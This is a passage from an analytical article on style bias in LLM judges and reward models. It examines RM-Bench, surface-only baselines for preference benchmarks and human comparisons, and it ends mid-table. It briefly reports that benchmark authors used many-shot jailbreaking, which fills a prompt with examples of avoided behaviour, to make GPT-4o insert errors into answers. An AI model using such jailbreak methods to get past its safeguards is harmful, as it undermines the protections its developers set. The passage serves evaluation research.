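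The check used only dilemmas where one piece of advice was clearly riskier, so style was less likely to affect the choice. A high rank correlation can also hide a large change for one model. If one of the study's 29 models moved 15 places and each model it passed moved one place, the correlation would still be 0.94. To detect favoritism toward a rewriter, researchers should also look separately at the scores of models related to the rewriter.

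Using more rewriters costs more and can't remove tendencies that they all share. For example, when Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise student essays, all three shifted the essays in much the same direction.

The model that writes or rewrites the answers, the model that checks them and the judge are less likely to share preferences or blind spots if they come from different model families. JudgeBiasBench used Gemini models for both rewriting and filtering, so the filter may have missed some of the rewriter's mistakes.

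Requiring unrelated models leaves fewer to choose from, which may exclude the best rewriter or checker. A study that compares judges from all the major families can't keep one rewriter unrelated to every judge, but it can rotate the rewriters and compare related with unrelated judges on the same pairs. Models with different names aren't necessarily independent. Pombal and colleagues note that many models may be related through similar training data or training on each other's outputs.

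Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Awuni and colleagues found that 18.5% of outcomes changed when they replaced a balanced panel with one in which a judge was related to one of the two competing models.

### What a common rewriter can't fix

A judge can still favor the answer it agrees with when both answers are written in the same style. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers would sound like the judge. They expected self-preference to fall, but it rose. They attribute the rise to the judge favoring the answer that matched its own beliefs once the differences in style were gone.

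The choice of rewriter shouldn't affect a perfect style-controlled pair, whose two answers make the same claims. But if the rewriter changes a claim in one answer, a judge from the rewriter's model family may be more likely to accept the new claim, because both models may have learned it. Using the same rewriter for both answers helps only if it makes the same change in both.

Using the same model to rewrite both responses can also remove the difference the researcher wants to study. Fish and colleagues compare the sentence "You'd be an idiot not to quit your job immediately" with a formal one that warns against putting off a resignation any longer. Both recommend the same action, but a reader may well find the blunt one riskier. A rewriter that made both polite would remove this difference along with any trace of the author.

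The rewriter may remove only part of the difference in tone, which is easy to miss. Suppose a judge scores a fully blunt answer 0.4 points lower than a fully polite one, and the penalty is proportional to the bluntness. If the rewriter softens the blunt version halfway, the measured effect is 0.2 points, and the judge seems half as sensitive to tone as it is. Researchers can guard against this by measuring the target attribute in the finished pair, and by asking for the blunt and polite versions directly instead of giving both answers a uniform style afterwards.

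## What does a benchmark built from style variants measure?

A benchmark built from style variants should measure whether an evaluator detects an error when presentation favors the wrong answer. If the variants also differ in content, the scores partly reflect how much weight the evaluator gives that content. The variants in *RM-Bench*, a test for reward models that researchers still use in 2026, differ in both style and content. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o rewrite a correct and a wrong answer to each prompt in plainer styles, then compared the two answers in every combination of styles.

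### How RM-Bench gets its right and wrong answers

The benchmark covers four domains, one of which has two kinds of prompt:

| Domain | Prompts | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Factual questions from AlpacaEval | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with errors inserted |
| Code | Programming tasks | A GPT-4o attempt that passes the tests | A GPT-4o attempt that fails them |
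| Math | Competition problems | A GPT-4o attempt with the right result | A GPT-4o attempt with a wrong result |
| Safety: should respond | Harmless questions that sound dangerous | GPT-4o's helpful answer | GPT-4o's refusal |
| Safety: should refuse | Harmful requests | GPT-4o's refusal | An uncensored Llama model's harmful answer |

For the chat domain, Liu and colleagues used many-shot jailbreaking to get GPT-4o to add errors to its own answers. This technique fills a prompt with examples of a behavior the model would normally avoid. Their jailbreaking prompt contains 23 examples of sentences with errors added, including one that mentions a nonexistent "middle cruciate ligament" in the human knee. People then checked that the original answer was accurate and that the altered one contained an error. If either check failed, Liu and colleagues dropped the chat prompt.

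An inserted error can be serious or trivial. Another of the 23 examples replaces salt with pepper in a recipe for tomatoes and eggs, which hardly makes the recipe worse.

For code and math, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and a program picked one correct and one wrong attempt. The mistakes occurred naturally, as in PPE, so the two attempts may also differ in other ways.

### Nine comparisons for each prompt

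The original answers are usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, so they serve as the most elaborate style. GPT-4o made the second style by removing the Markdown, with an instruction not to alter the content. It made the third by summarizing the plain-text version. Three correct and three wrong answers give nine comparisons:

| Correct answer | Against concise wrong answer | Against plain-text wrong answer | Against Markdown wrong answer |
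|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed, plain text | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Each cell of the matrix holds the share of prompts for which the evaluator scores the correct answer higher. Easy, normal and hard accuracy each average three cells, and the overall score weights the four domains equally. The scoring code in THU-KEG's public *RM-Bench* repository counts a tie as an error. This hardly affects reward models, whose scores rarely tie, but it would penalize a judge that grades answers from 1 to 10.

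Because the styles are fully crossed, a preference for one style can't raise the overall score. An evaluator that always picks the more elaborate answer, and guesses when the styles match, gets about 100% on easy, 50% on normal and 0% on hard comparisons. One that always picks the plainer answer gets the reverse, so both average 50%.

### One reward model's chat results

Liu and colleagues print the chat matrix for FsfairX, the older reward model that NCSOFT tried to improve. These are its three hard cells, with counts calculated from the percentages:

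| Correct answer | Wrong answer | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | Detailed, plain text | 3.83% (7 of 183) |
| Concise | Detailed, Markdown | 2.19% (4 of 183) |
| Detailed, plain text | Detailed, Markdown | 49.73% (91 of 183) |

The average is (3.83 + 2.19 + 49.73)/3, or 18.6%. Normal accuracy is 72.1% (396 of 549 comparisons) and easy accuracy is 93.3% (512 of 549).

FsfairX got 447 hard comparisons wrong, and 355 of those paired a concise correct answer with a detailed wrong one. In the remaining hard cell, where both answers are detailed, it was right 49.7% of the time. That is still a sign of style bias, since it was right 72% of the time when the styles matched. But if its accuracy had been 49.7% in all three hard cells, the gap between normal and hard accuracy would have been 22 points instead of 54.

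The preprint gives two sizes for the chat domain, 183 prompts in the text and 129 in a table of statistics. The FsfairX results must come from 183 prompts, because no whole number of prompts out of 129 gives 3.83%. The released data probably contain 129, because *AdaJudge* (2026) counts about 1,330 prompts in the whole benchmark, and the four domains add up to 1,327 with 129 chat prompts and 1,381 with 183. Chat scores from 2024 may therefore not be directly comparable with later ones.

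### How much the rewrites remove

The statistics table also lists the average number of tokens in each version. For chat, these averages may describe the smaller set of prompts.

| Domain | Correct: concise | Correct: plain text | Correct: Markdown | Wrong: concise | Wrong: plain text | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 | 351 | 423 | 40 | 406 | 489 |
| Safety | 25 | 172 | 385 | 29 | 183 | 438 |
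| Math | 319 | 500 | 720 | 321 | 504 | 720 |
| Code | 503 | 628 | 664 | 488 | 623 | 658 |

In the two chat cells where FsfairX almost always fails, a correct answer of about 40 tokens is paired with a wrong one at least ten times as long. A summary that cuts 351 tokens to 40 has to drop most of the claims, so "style" here includes how much information the answer contains.

A reward model could fail these comparisons without caring about style at all. Suppose it gives 1 point for each true claim, subtracts 5 for each false one, and ignores length and formatting:

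| Answer | True claims | False claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, concise | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct, detailed | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Wrong, concise | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Wrong, detailed | 12 | 1 | 7 |

This model gets every easy and normal comparison right, but only 33% of the hard ones. In one hard comparison, it gives the detailed wrong answer 7 points and the concise correct one 2. To get all the hard comparisons right, it would have to subtract more than 10 points for a false claim. Whether it should subtract that much depends on the error. A person might well prefer a full recipe with pepper instead of salt to a one-sentence summary of the correct recipe, but not a full explanation of a medicine with the wrong dose to a short, correct one.

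FsfairX may reward length, information or both, and the matrix doesn't show which. A padded version of the concise answer, like the one in the Venus example, would help separate the two. The prompts, such as "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?", often don't indicate how much detail the user wants, whereas the prompts in RMGAP are written to suit a particular style.

### Removing Markdown also removes text

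The plain-text versions are shorter than the Markdown versions in every domain, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of formatting. In chat, the correct plain-text answer has 351 tokens on average and the wrong Markdown answer has 489, which is 39% more. The 49.7% accuracy on these pairs therefore reflects length as well as formatting.

Markdown symbols use some tokens, which could explain the 5% drop in length for code, but they can't plausibly explain the drop for safety, where removing the Markdown more than halved the average length of both correct and wrong answers.

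In the paper's Schrödinger example, the correct Markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom with a 50% chance of decaying, the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison. The plain-text answer mentions none of these and adds that the experiment is "metaphorical and not real". Both printed answers are much shorter than the benchmark's averages, so they may be abridged, but as printed they differ in far more than formatting.

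Some rewrites also make errors harder to see. In one coding example, the task is to round numbers that end in .5 away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong solution uses Python's built-in rounding function, which turns 14.5 into 14. The detailed plain-text version falsely states that the function rounds such numbers away from zero. The concise version omits this claim, so an evaluator has to find the mistake from the code alone.

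A math example has a similar problem. The detailed wrong solution includes arccos(0) = π/2, which contradicts its own conclusion, and the concise version omits this. In both examples, the detailed wrong answer gives an evaluator more evidence of the error, which should raise hard accuracy. Removing content from the correct answer lowers hard accuracy, and the size of each effect is unknown.

Liu and colleagues describe unit tests and human checks on the original answers, before the style rewrites, but no separate check of the rewritten versions. In the coding example, GPT-4o shortened the correct program as well as the explanation, and rewriting a program can introduce a bug. Rerunning the unit tests on every version would catch this.

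### The same bias can give different scores

According to the abstract, state-of-the-art models reach only 46.6% accuracy when style interferes, below the 50% expected from guessing. That figure is the hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in 2024. The abstract of the version Liu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2025 has the same figure.

Skywork's hard accuracy averaged 46.6% across four domains but differed widely between them. It was 33.9% in chat, 28.4% in math and 30.7% in code, so it must have been about 93% in safety.

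Concise correct answers in the safety domain average 25 tokens, compared with 438 for wrong answers in Markdown, so a smaller difference in style doesn't explain the safety result. But a refusal is easy to tell apart from instructions for robbing a bank, whereas a wrong step in a math solution is easy to miss.

A style bias changes which response is preferred only when it outweighs the reward for correctness. The same bias can therefore cause many errors in math but few in safety, if the reward for correctness is larger in safety.

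Results for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward fit this explanation. The model scores correctness and verbosity separately, and its correctness scores clearly distinguished right from wrong answers only in the safety domain. In math and code, the correctness scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

A low hard score can therefore come from a strong style bias or from difficulty recognizing the errors. Comparing it with normal accuracy, which is measured when the styles match, helps distinguish these causes. Skywork's normal accuracy in math was 65.9%, so it could detect some of the errors.

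### Other differences between right and wrong answers

Wrong chat answers are about 16% longer than correct ones in both detailed styles, even though inserting an error shouldn't require much extra text. An evaluator that favors long answers therefore loses some accuracy even in the normal comparisons, and one that favors short answers gains some. The effect on the whole benchmark is probably modest, since correct and wrong answers have nearly equal average lengths in math and code, and surface form predicts RM-Bench's labels poorly.

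In the safety domain, a second confound is which model wrote each answer. Liu and colleagues write that the same model generates both answers, but for 284 of the 441 safety prompts, GPT-4o wrote the refusal and the uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answer. A reward model that favors GPT-4o's phrasing would score higher on these prompts. GPT-4o then rewrote both answers to produce the plainer styles, which should reduce the difference in phrasing, but the difference remains in the Markdown answers.

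In the other 157 safety prompts, the giveaway is that the wrong answer is a refusal, which the instructions tell GPT-4o to open with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." An evaluator that always prefers the refusal would get these prompts wrong but the 284 harmful requests right, scoring 64% on safety without judging whether any request was harmful. Always preferring the answer would reverse those results. Separate scores for the two kinds of prompt would expose both strategies.

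Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark varies only length and Markdown, though they noticed a reward model that strongly preferred code that came with no explanation. Reward models may also favor stock phrases such as "think step by step". They respond to the concern that a benchmark written by GPT-4o might favor certain evaluators by noting that none of the reward models they tested was based on GPT-4o.

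### The case for the design

Crossing the styles has a large advantage over collecting pairs in which style and quality happen to conflict. The same prompts and underlying answers appear in all three conditions, so normal accuracy provides a baseline for the other two. Collected pairs, such as those in Arena-StyleConflict, have no such baseline. Checking the original answers also makes the correctness labels more reliable than a single person's vote.

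Liu and colleagues also argue that the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be for training. They examined four reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, and the language models that developers had trained with them. When Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an LLM judge, corrected its scores for style, the language models' scores fell less if their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat.

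This is the result one would hope for, but it depends heavily on one reward model. Three of the four models have hard accuracies between 12.6% and 20.2% in chat, and the fourth has 52.8%. Any other difference in the fourth model's training data could also explain the trend.

They also compared RM-Bench scores with the language models' performance on math, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07) for RM-Bench and 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench, an earlier benchmark. These p-values imply 12 data points, presumably four models in three domains. If the points were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. The data are compatible with RM-Bench being useful, but there are too few points to show that it predicts performance better than RewardBench.

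The comparison also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code, on the grounds that models write code in a consistent style. The comparison therefore does not test hard accuracy alone. Liu and colleagues caution that the relationship may not hold for other base models or training methods.

Some researchers use RM-Bench's content without its style test. In *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues left out the benchmark's style control because they had their own style analysis, a regression much like Chatbot Arena's, not because they objected to the rewrites. Because of this omission, their chat, code and math scores shouldn't be ranked alongside ordinary RM-Bench scores.

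### Newer scores and attempts at debiasing

The 46.6% figure is now mainly of historical interest. In 2025, THU-KEG published results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model used as a pairwise judge. It scored 85.3% overall and 80.2% on hard comparisons, including 72.6% in chat and 93.0% in math.

Even in 2024, some reward models scored much higher than Skywork on hard comparisons. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct reached 69.4% on hard comparisons but only 57.5% on easy ones, and a Tülu model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data reached 69.6% on hard and 53.6% on easy. Both did better when the correct answer was plainer, so they seem to favor plain or short answers. Ranking models by hard accuracy alone would reward that preference.

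The old pattern persists in some newly trained reward models. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained one from Gemma 2 9B on a public preference dataset and then tried to reduce its style bias without collecting new data. They estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's losses on RM-Bench. They then reweighted the pairs to make the model worse on easy comparisons and better on hard ones, and trained it again. One version used three targets, and another used fifteen, with separate targets for each domain and both kinds of safety prompt:

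| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% |

With three targets, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Normal accuracy barely changed, so the model became less responsive to style but no better at recognizing errors. It also became much less accurate on harmless safety prompts that sound dangerous. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced this drop mainly to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with an ablation.

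The targets came from RM-Bench, so improvement on its hard comparisons is weaker evidence than improvement on an independent test would be. On RewardBench 2, accuracy fell by 1.4 points with three targets and by 4.3 points with fifteen.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports the same trade-off for existing debiasing methods, which consistently raised hard accuracy and lowered easy accuracy. It treats the lower easy accuracy as a drawback and presents its own method, which changes the activity of individual neurons, as a way to avoid it. But a model that gets easy comparisons right because of their style should lose some of that accuracy when the bias is removed. A fall in normal accuracy would be more worrying, because style can't help the model on normal comparisons.

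Training against the hard comparisons could also overcorrect. Two of the three kinds reward choosing a concise answer over a detailed one, so a reward model can score higher by giving less weight to useful detail. It might then resemble the newer models in the study by Fein and colleagues, which chose correct math solutions less often when they were long.

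## Can a preference benchmark be solved without reading the content?

Preference benchmarks can usually be solved only in part without reading the content, but simple measures of length, punctuation and wording can still predict the labels much better than chance. On three well-known benchmarks, these measures reproduce between 62% and 67% of the labels, compared with 50% for random choices. Part of an evaluator's score on these benchmarks may therefore come from surface form.

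### Surface-only baselines

A surface-only baseline is a deliberately limited predictor that tries to guess which answer a benchmark labels as chosen. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues used three of them:

- **Length:** the number of words in the answer.
- **Surface counts:** ten numbers, including the number of line breaks, the average word length, and how often digits, capitals, hedges and words such as "all" or "never" occur.
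- **Character sequences:** up to 20,000 short strings of three to five characters.

Each predictor is a logistic regression trained on part of the benchmark to predict the labels of the rest. Chen and colleagues kept items from the same source on the same side of this split, so that a predictor couldn't succeed by recognizing topics from its training data. They also retrained the predictors on shuffled labels, and the results fell to about chance, as expected.

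These features carry some information about content. Hedges affect what an answer claims, and "sorry" has five characters, so the third predictor could learn to recognize refusals. But none of the predictors can check a fact or determine whether an answer fits the question.

### Validation power

Chen and colleagues use such baselines to define a benchmark's validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − best surface-only agreement with the labels

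Suppose people agree with 90% of the labels on one benchmark, and the best predictor that uses only surface features matches 60%. The validation power is the difference, 30 percentage points, and an evaluator that scores 85% must be using something beyond those surface features. On another benchmark, people agree with 70% of the labels and the surface-only predictor matches 68%. An evaluator that scores 70% there does as well as people, but it could score 68% from surface features alone.

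The labels on the second benchmark may all be correct. But even with correct labels, a math test can't show whether an evaluator can do math if the correct answer is always the shorter one, because the evaluator could get a perfect score by picking the shorter answer.

Human agreement can be low. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and practicing attorneys' comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report human agreement for the public benchmarks they audited, so their results give only the second term of the formula. A better surface-only predictor could raise that term, so any value of validation power is an upper limit.

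### The audit of five public label sets

Chen and colleagues tested four benchmarks made of pairs and HelpSteer2, which has ratings of single answers. The table gives accuracy and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs | Accuracy, both answers visible | Kappa, both visible | Kappa, one visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | How each answer was made or selected | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
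| RewardBench 2 | How each answer was made or selected | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | How each answer was made or selected | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | – | – | – | 0.068 |

Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. But surface form predicts the labels of both equally well, so making a benchmark harder doesn't necessarily make it less dependent on form.

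RM-Bench has the lowest paired result, 54.7%, and Chen and colleagues recommend its design, which writes each right and wrong answer in three styles. However, the audit's 3,981 pairs are exactly three for each of 1,327 prompts, so it probably covers only the comparisons in which both answers have the same style. If so, the 54.7% does not apply to RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where a rule that always picks the plainer answer would be right almost every time.

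For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on a dataset that some of them had built, in which the way each answer was generated fully determines its label. The surface-only predictor got 99.6% of those pairs right. It did far worse on the public benchmarks, where many evaluators score far above it. The reward model ArmoRM, for example, scored between 76.8% and 97.3% on RewardBench's four main sections.

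The baselines also have an advantage over an ordinary evaluator because they learn from the benchmark's own labels. An ordinary evaluator gains from a leak only if it already happens to favor the responses that the leak marks as preferred. Chen and colleagues trained predictors on one label set and tested them on another. In the only two combinations where this was possible, kappa fell to 0.157 and 0.109, so many of the useful cues were specific to one benchmark.

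### One answer at a time

A predictor that sees single answers can miss a leak that is obvious in pairs. Suppose a benchmark has three pairs:

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | 40 words | 60 words |
| An explanation | 200 words | 300 words |
| An essay | 600 words | 900 words |

The rule "prefer the shorter answer" gets every pair right. A predictor that sees one answer at a time can't compare lengths, so it has to use a fixed cutoff, such as "chosen if under 250 words", and no cutoff gets more than four of the six answers right.

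Chen and colleagues write that the public benchmarks looked sound in their single-answer test but not in the paired test. However, they report the single-answer results as kappas (0.07 to 0.30) and the paired results as accuracies (55% to 67%), so the two ranges can't be compared directly. When both are expressed as kappas, the paired result is higher than the single-answer result for RewardBench 2 and MT-Bench, by about 0.05 each, and lower for RewardBench and RM-Bench.

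A lower paired result is odd, because anyone can turn a single-answer predictor into an equally accurate paired one. If it labels one answer as chosen and the other as rejected, follow it, and if it gives both the same label, toss a coin. When half the answers are chosen ones, as in these two benchmarks, a kappa of k corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + k)/2:

- RewardBench: (1 + 0.303)/2 ≈ 65%
- RM-Bench: (1 + 0.221)/2 ≈ 61%

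If the single-answer figures are sound, surface form therefore predicts at least 65% of RewardBench's labels and 61% of RM-Bench's, and the paired predictors missed some of the available cues. RM-Bench would still do better than the other three, but its lead would be smaller than it appears from the 54.7% figure.

### The length control in RewardBench

The audit also found a bias toward shorter answers in RewardBench. The chosen answer is longer in only 40.3% of pairs, so Chen and colleagues calculate that always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. They say that RewardBench required chosen answers to be no longer than rejected ones, and that this reversed the usual length confound instead of removing it.

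Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) write in *RewardBench* that they designed the benchmark so that chosen answers are "either a similar length or shorter". Their example is 95 pairs from two models of different quality but similar average length, 1,790 characters for the chosen answers and 1,774 for the rejected ones. This is looser than a strict limit, because matching averages doesn't constrain any single pair. The chosen answer is longer 40.3% of the time, which a strict limit would have prevented.

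The length control may not be the main cause of the imbalance. In 490 of the 2,985 pairs, the chosen answer is a refusal or another safe reply to a harmful request, and such replies are often shorter than the harmful answer. The chosen response answers the request and the rejected one refuses in only 250 pairs. Another 447 pairs compare a math problem's reference solution with a model's faulty attempt, and the two may differ in length for reasons unrelated to any control.

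The 59.7% may also be too high. It is exactly 100% minus 40.3%, so it includes any pairs of equal length as successes for the rule of picking the shorter answer. About a third of the pairs are programs with and without a bug, and Lambert and colleagues note that these often differ by only one or two tokens. If 10% of all pairs were the same length and the rule guessed on those, its accuracy would be 54.7%.

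Even a small bias toward short answers can affect a ranking. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalize long correct solutions. RewardBench could give these models higher scores for doing so. Reporting how well a "prefer the shorter" rule scores on each section would show where this matters and whether opposite biases cancel in the total, for example if longer answers tend to win in chat and shorter ones in safety.

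### Why surface form predicts human votes

MT-Bench has the most predictable labels of the four, although they come from people who compared the answers. Chen and colleagues had expected human votes to be the hardest to predict from surface form. They offer two possible explanations but say their data can't distinguish between them.

One possible explanation is that human votes can carry surface cues too, which would make the account of how labels leak incomplete. For instance, voters may skim and pick whichever answer looks more thorough. Another is that people really do prefer longer answers, or something that goes with length, such as completeness.

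*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that users prefer longer answers on average, even when judged accuracy is the same, which is some evidence that the preference for length is real. The average effect of length was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, so about 90% of users prefer longer answers if tastes are normally distributed. Tastes for links, emoji and tables varied much more, and many users had the opposite preference from the average. But answers with the same accuracy can differ in completeness, so users may have wanted the extra information more than the extra words.

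A third possibility is that surface form reveals which model wrote the answer. If one model is better than another and has a recognizable style, a predictor can pick the better answer by recognizing the model.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, found this pattern in EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people choose the more accurate of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. These are the scores on 1,625 pairs, using a measure similar to accuracy:

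| Predictor | Score |
|---|---|
| Lengths of the descriptions | 56.1 |
| Names of the models that wrote them | 65.5 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 |
| Most of the trained judges, which read the text and in some cases watched the video | 66.5–67.2 |

The judges could have inferred which model wrote each description without seeing the models' names, since a simple text classifier identified the model 99.5% of the time. In 552 pairs, people preferred the description from the model that usually loses. Trained judges still sided with the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs.

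Such exceptions can help reveal judges that rely on style, but labeling errors are more common among them. Suppose the usual winner really is better in 70% of pairs, and 10% of the labels are wrong at random. The label then contradicts the usual winner in 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34% of pairs, and about a fifth of those labels are errors. A perfect judge would agree with 90% of all labels but only 79% of those on the exceptions. Errors at that rate could not explain the EmoPrefer result, because a perfect judge would still side with the usual winner in only 21% of the exceptions.

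*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared answers from the same model, where authorship can't help predict which one people prefer. A set of text features that included length, relevance and refusals predicted people's choices in only 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs. This fits the idea that authorship explains part of the 67.4% on MT-Bench, but two answers from one model also tend to differ less in length and formatting, which makes those features less useful for prediction.

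The explanation matters for training because a developer would want a reward model to learn a real preference for complete answers, but not a habit of skimming. All three explanations cause the same problem when testing judges. The best evaluator Lambert and colleagues tested matched 72.5% of MT-Bench's human votes, only about 5 points more than the surface-only predictor. The two studies may have selected the votes differently, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

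### The artifact tests in *Personalized RewardBench*

A benchmark's makers can run such checks before publishing it. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini-3-Flash wrote a chosen answer that met the user's specific requirements and a rejected answer designed to avoid them. One instruction produced all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, so the two groups could easily have differed in style.

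To check this, Ma and colleagues trained two style-only classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and the other used five measures, including length and punctuation:

| Classifier | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Length, punctuation and similar measures | 62.4% | 63.3% | 64.9% |

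Ma and colleagues conclude that style can't reliably separate the two kinds of answer. But these figures are about as high as the 62.4% that Chen and colleagues treat as a leak in RewardBench. In the arts section, 9 of the 17 general-purpose evaluators scored below the function-word classifier, though the classifier had the advantage of training on the benchmark.

When Gemini-3-Flash received the user's requirements, it chose correctly in 97.8% to 99.1% of cases, far more than style alone could explain. But most of the evaluators' reported scores come from tests without those requirements, and nobody has measured how well people would do without them. If an evaluator scores 65% without the requirements, the style test can't rule out that it used a shortcut.

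Some of the style difference may not be an artifact, since an answer that covers several personal requirements may need more sentences. Human raters also found the rejected answers slightly less helpful in general, giving them 4.30 to 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.89 to 4.97 for the chosen ones. An evaluator could therefore score better by recognizing ordinary quality.

In a second test, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct paraphrased every answer, and six reward models scored the new versions. Their accuracy changed by −2.1 to +0.8 percentage points. This is good evidence that the reward models don't depend on particular stock phrases. It is weaker evidence against other shortcuts, because a paraphrase can keep the original's length, number of sentences and order of points.

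Ma and colleagues cite a fall in word overlap between chosen and rejected answers, from 0.404 to 0.344, as evidence that paraphrasing erased the stylistic fingerprint. But lower overlap means the two answers became less alike, which could make them easier to tell apart by style. For two of the six reward models, the accuracies before paraphrasing are also about 6 points lower than in the main results, a bigger difference than any that paraphrasing caused. Running the two style classifiers again on the paraphrased answers would directly test whether the stylistic cues had disappeared.

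## When a judge prefers the rewritten answer, is that a bias?

A preference for the rewritten answer is a bias if the judge reacts to style in a way that readers do not. But the rewrite may be a better answer, or people may favor its style as much as the judge does. The judge's verdicts look the same in all three cases, so researchers need human votes on the same pairs to interpret them.

### Three explanations for one preference

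Suppose a rewriter turns 100 plain answers into lists, and a judge prefers the list in 80 of the pairs.

| Explanation | What people would do with the same pairs |
|---|---|
| The judge rewards lists as such | Choose the list about half the time or less |
| The rewriter improved the answers, for example by correcting mistakes | Choose the list most of the time and rate its content higher |
| People also like lists | Choose the list most of the time but rate the content as equal |

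Human votes alone can show that the judge's preference differs from people's. If people also prefer the rewritten answer, votes can't show whether it is better or whether people and the judge share a taste. To distinguish the two, raters must also assess the content separately, as they did for *Inside the Unfair Judge*.

A judge can also share a human preference but apply it too strongly. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, people preferred answers with more diverse citations. Four LLM evaluators had a similar but stronger preference, which raised the win rate of those answers by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

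LLM judges and people may agree about what each answer is like and still choose differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), all seven people found answer A warmer and answer B more direct, as did every LLM judge that saw a difference. But 15 of the 21 LLM judges preferred A, while four of the seven people preferred B. A one-vote majority is weak evidence of a human preference. Answer A was also cut off in the source dataset, which may have affected people and judges differently.

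### People and judges on the same Markdown pairs

Soumik defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share. To test whether the strong preference for Markdown met this definition, he and a volunteer each chose the answer they would rather read and use in 30 of the pairs. They saw the answers in a random order, with the formatting as it would appear on screen.

| Who chose | Markdown | Prose | Markdown share, ignoring ties |
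|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | 43% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% | 57% |

Soumik compares the figures in the first column, which makes Llama look less biased than Claude. But Llama called about a quarter of the pairs ties, and the two people called none. When Llama did choose, it almost always chose Markdown. GPT-4o's choices match the human rate exactly.

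The human rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which is close to chance. Even if the true human rate were 70%, most of the judges' rates would still be far from it. But one of the two people was Soumik himself, and two readers can't represent everyone who reads model answers.

The judges' preference also varied by topic. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose Markdown for math and factual questions but had no overall preference between formats for creative writing. Soumik suggests that judges may be responding to a real advantage, since headings and code blocks help more in technical answers. Thirty pairs across five topics are too few to check whether people show the same pattern.

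### Five features in reward models and LLM judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human votes for a wider set of features. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions and turned each answer into a pair by double rewriting, as in RATE. One version amplified the feature and the other reduced it.

| Feature | What the amplified answer does | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Uses more words | Real user questions |
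| Structure | Organizes its points, for example in a list | Real user questions |
| Jargon | Uses technical terms | Real user questions |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user | Generated questions that express an opinion |
| Vagueness | Makes many general claims instead of a few specific ones | Questions about language-processing research |

The researchers tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Three people also judged each pair. For four of the features, these were paid participants recruited through Prolific. For vagueness, which required specialist knowledge, the researchers judged the pairs themselves.

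The study uses two measures:

- **Skew** is the share of pairs in which an evaluator prefers the amplified answer.
- **Miscalibration** is the share of pairs in which the evaluator and the human majority choose different answers.

Two evaluators can have the same skew and still disagree. If a reward model prefers the longer answer in 50 of 100 pairs and people prefer it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair, so miscalibration is 100%. Different skews guarantee some disagreement. If the skews are 60% and 34%, the two evaluators must disagree on at least 26% of the pairs.

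These are the averages for the four reward models:

| Feature | Reward models' skew | People's skew | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
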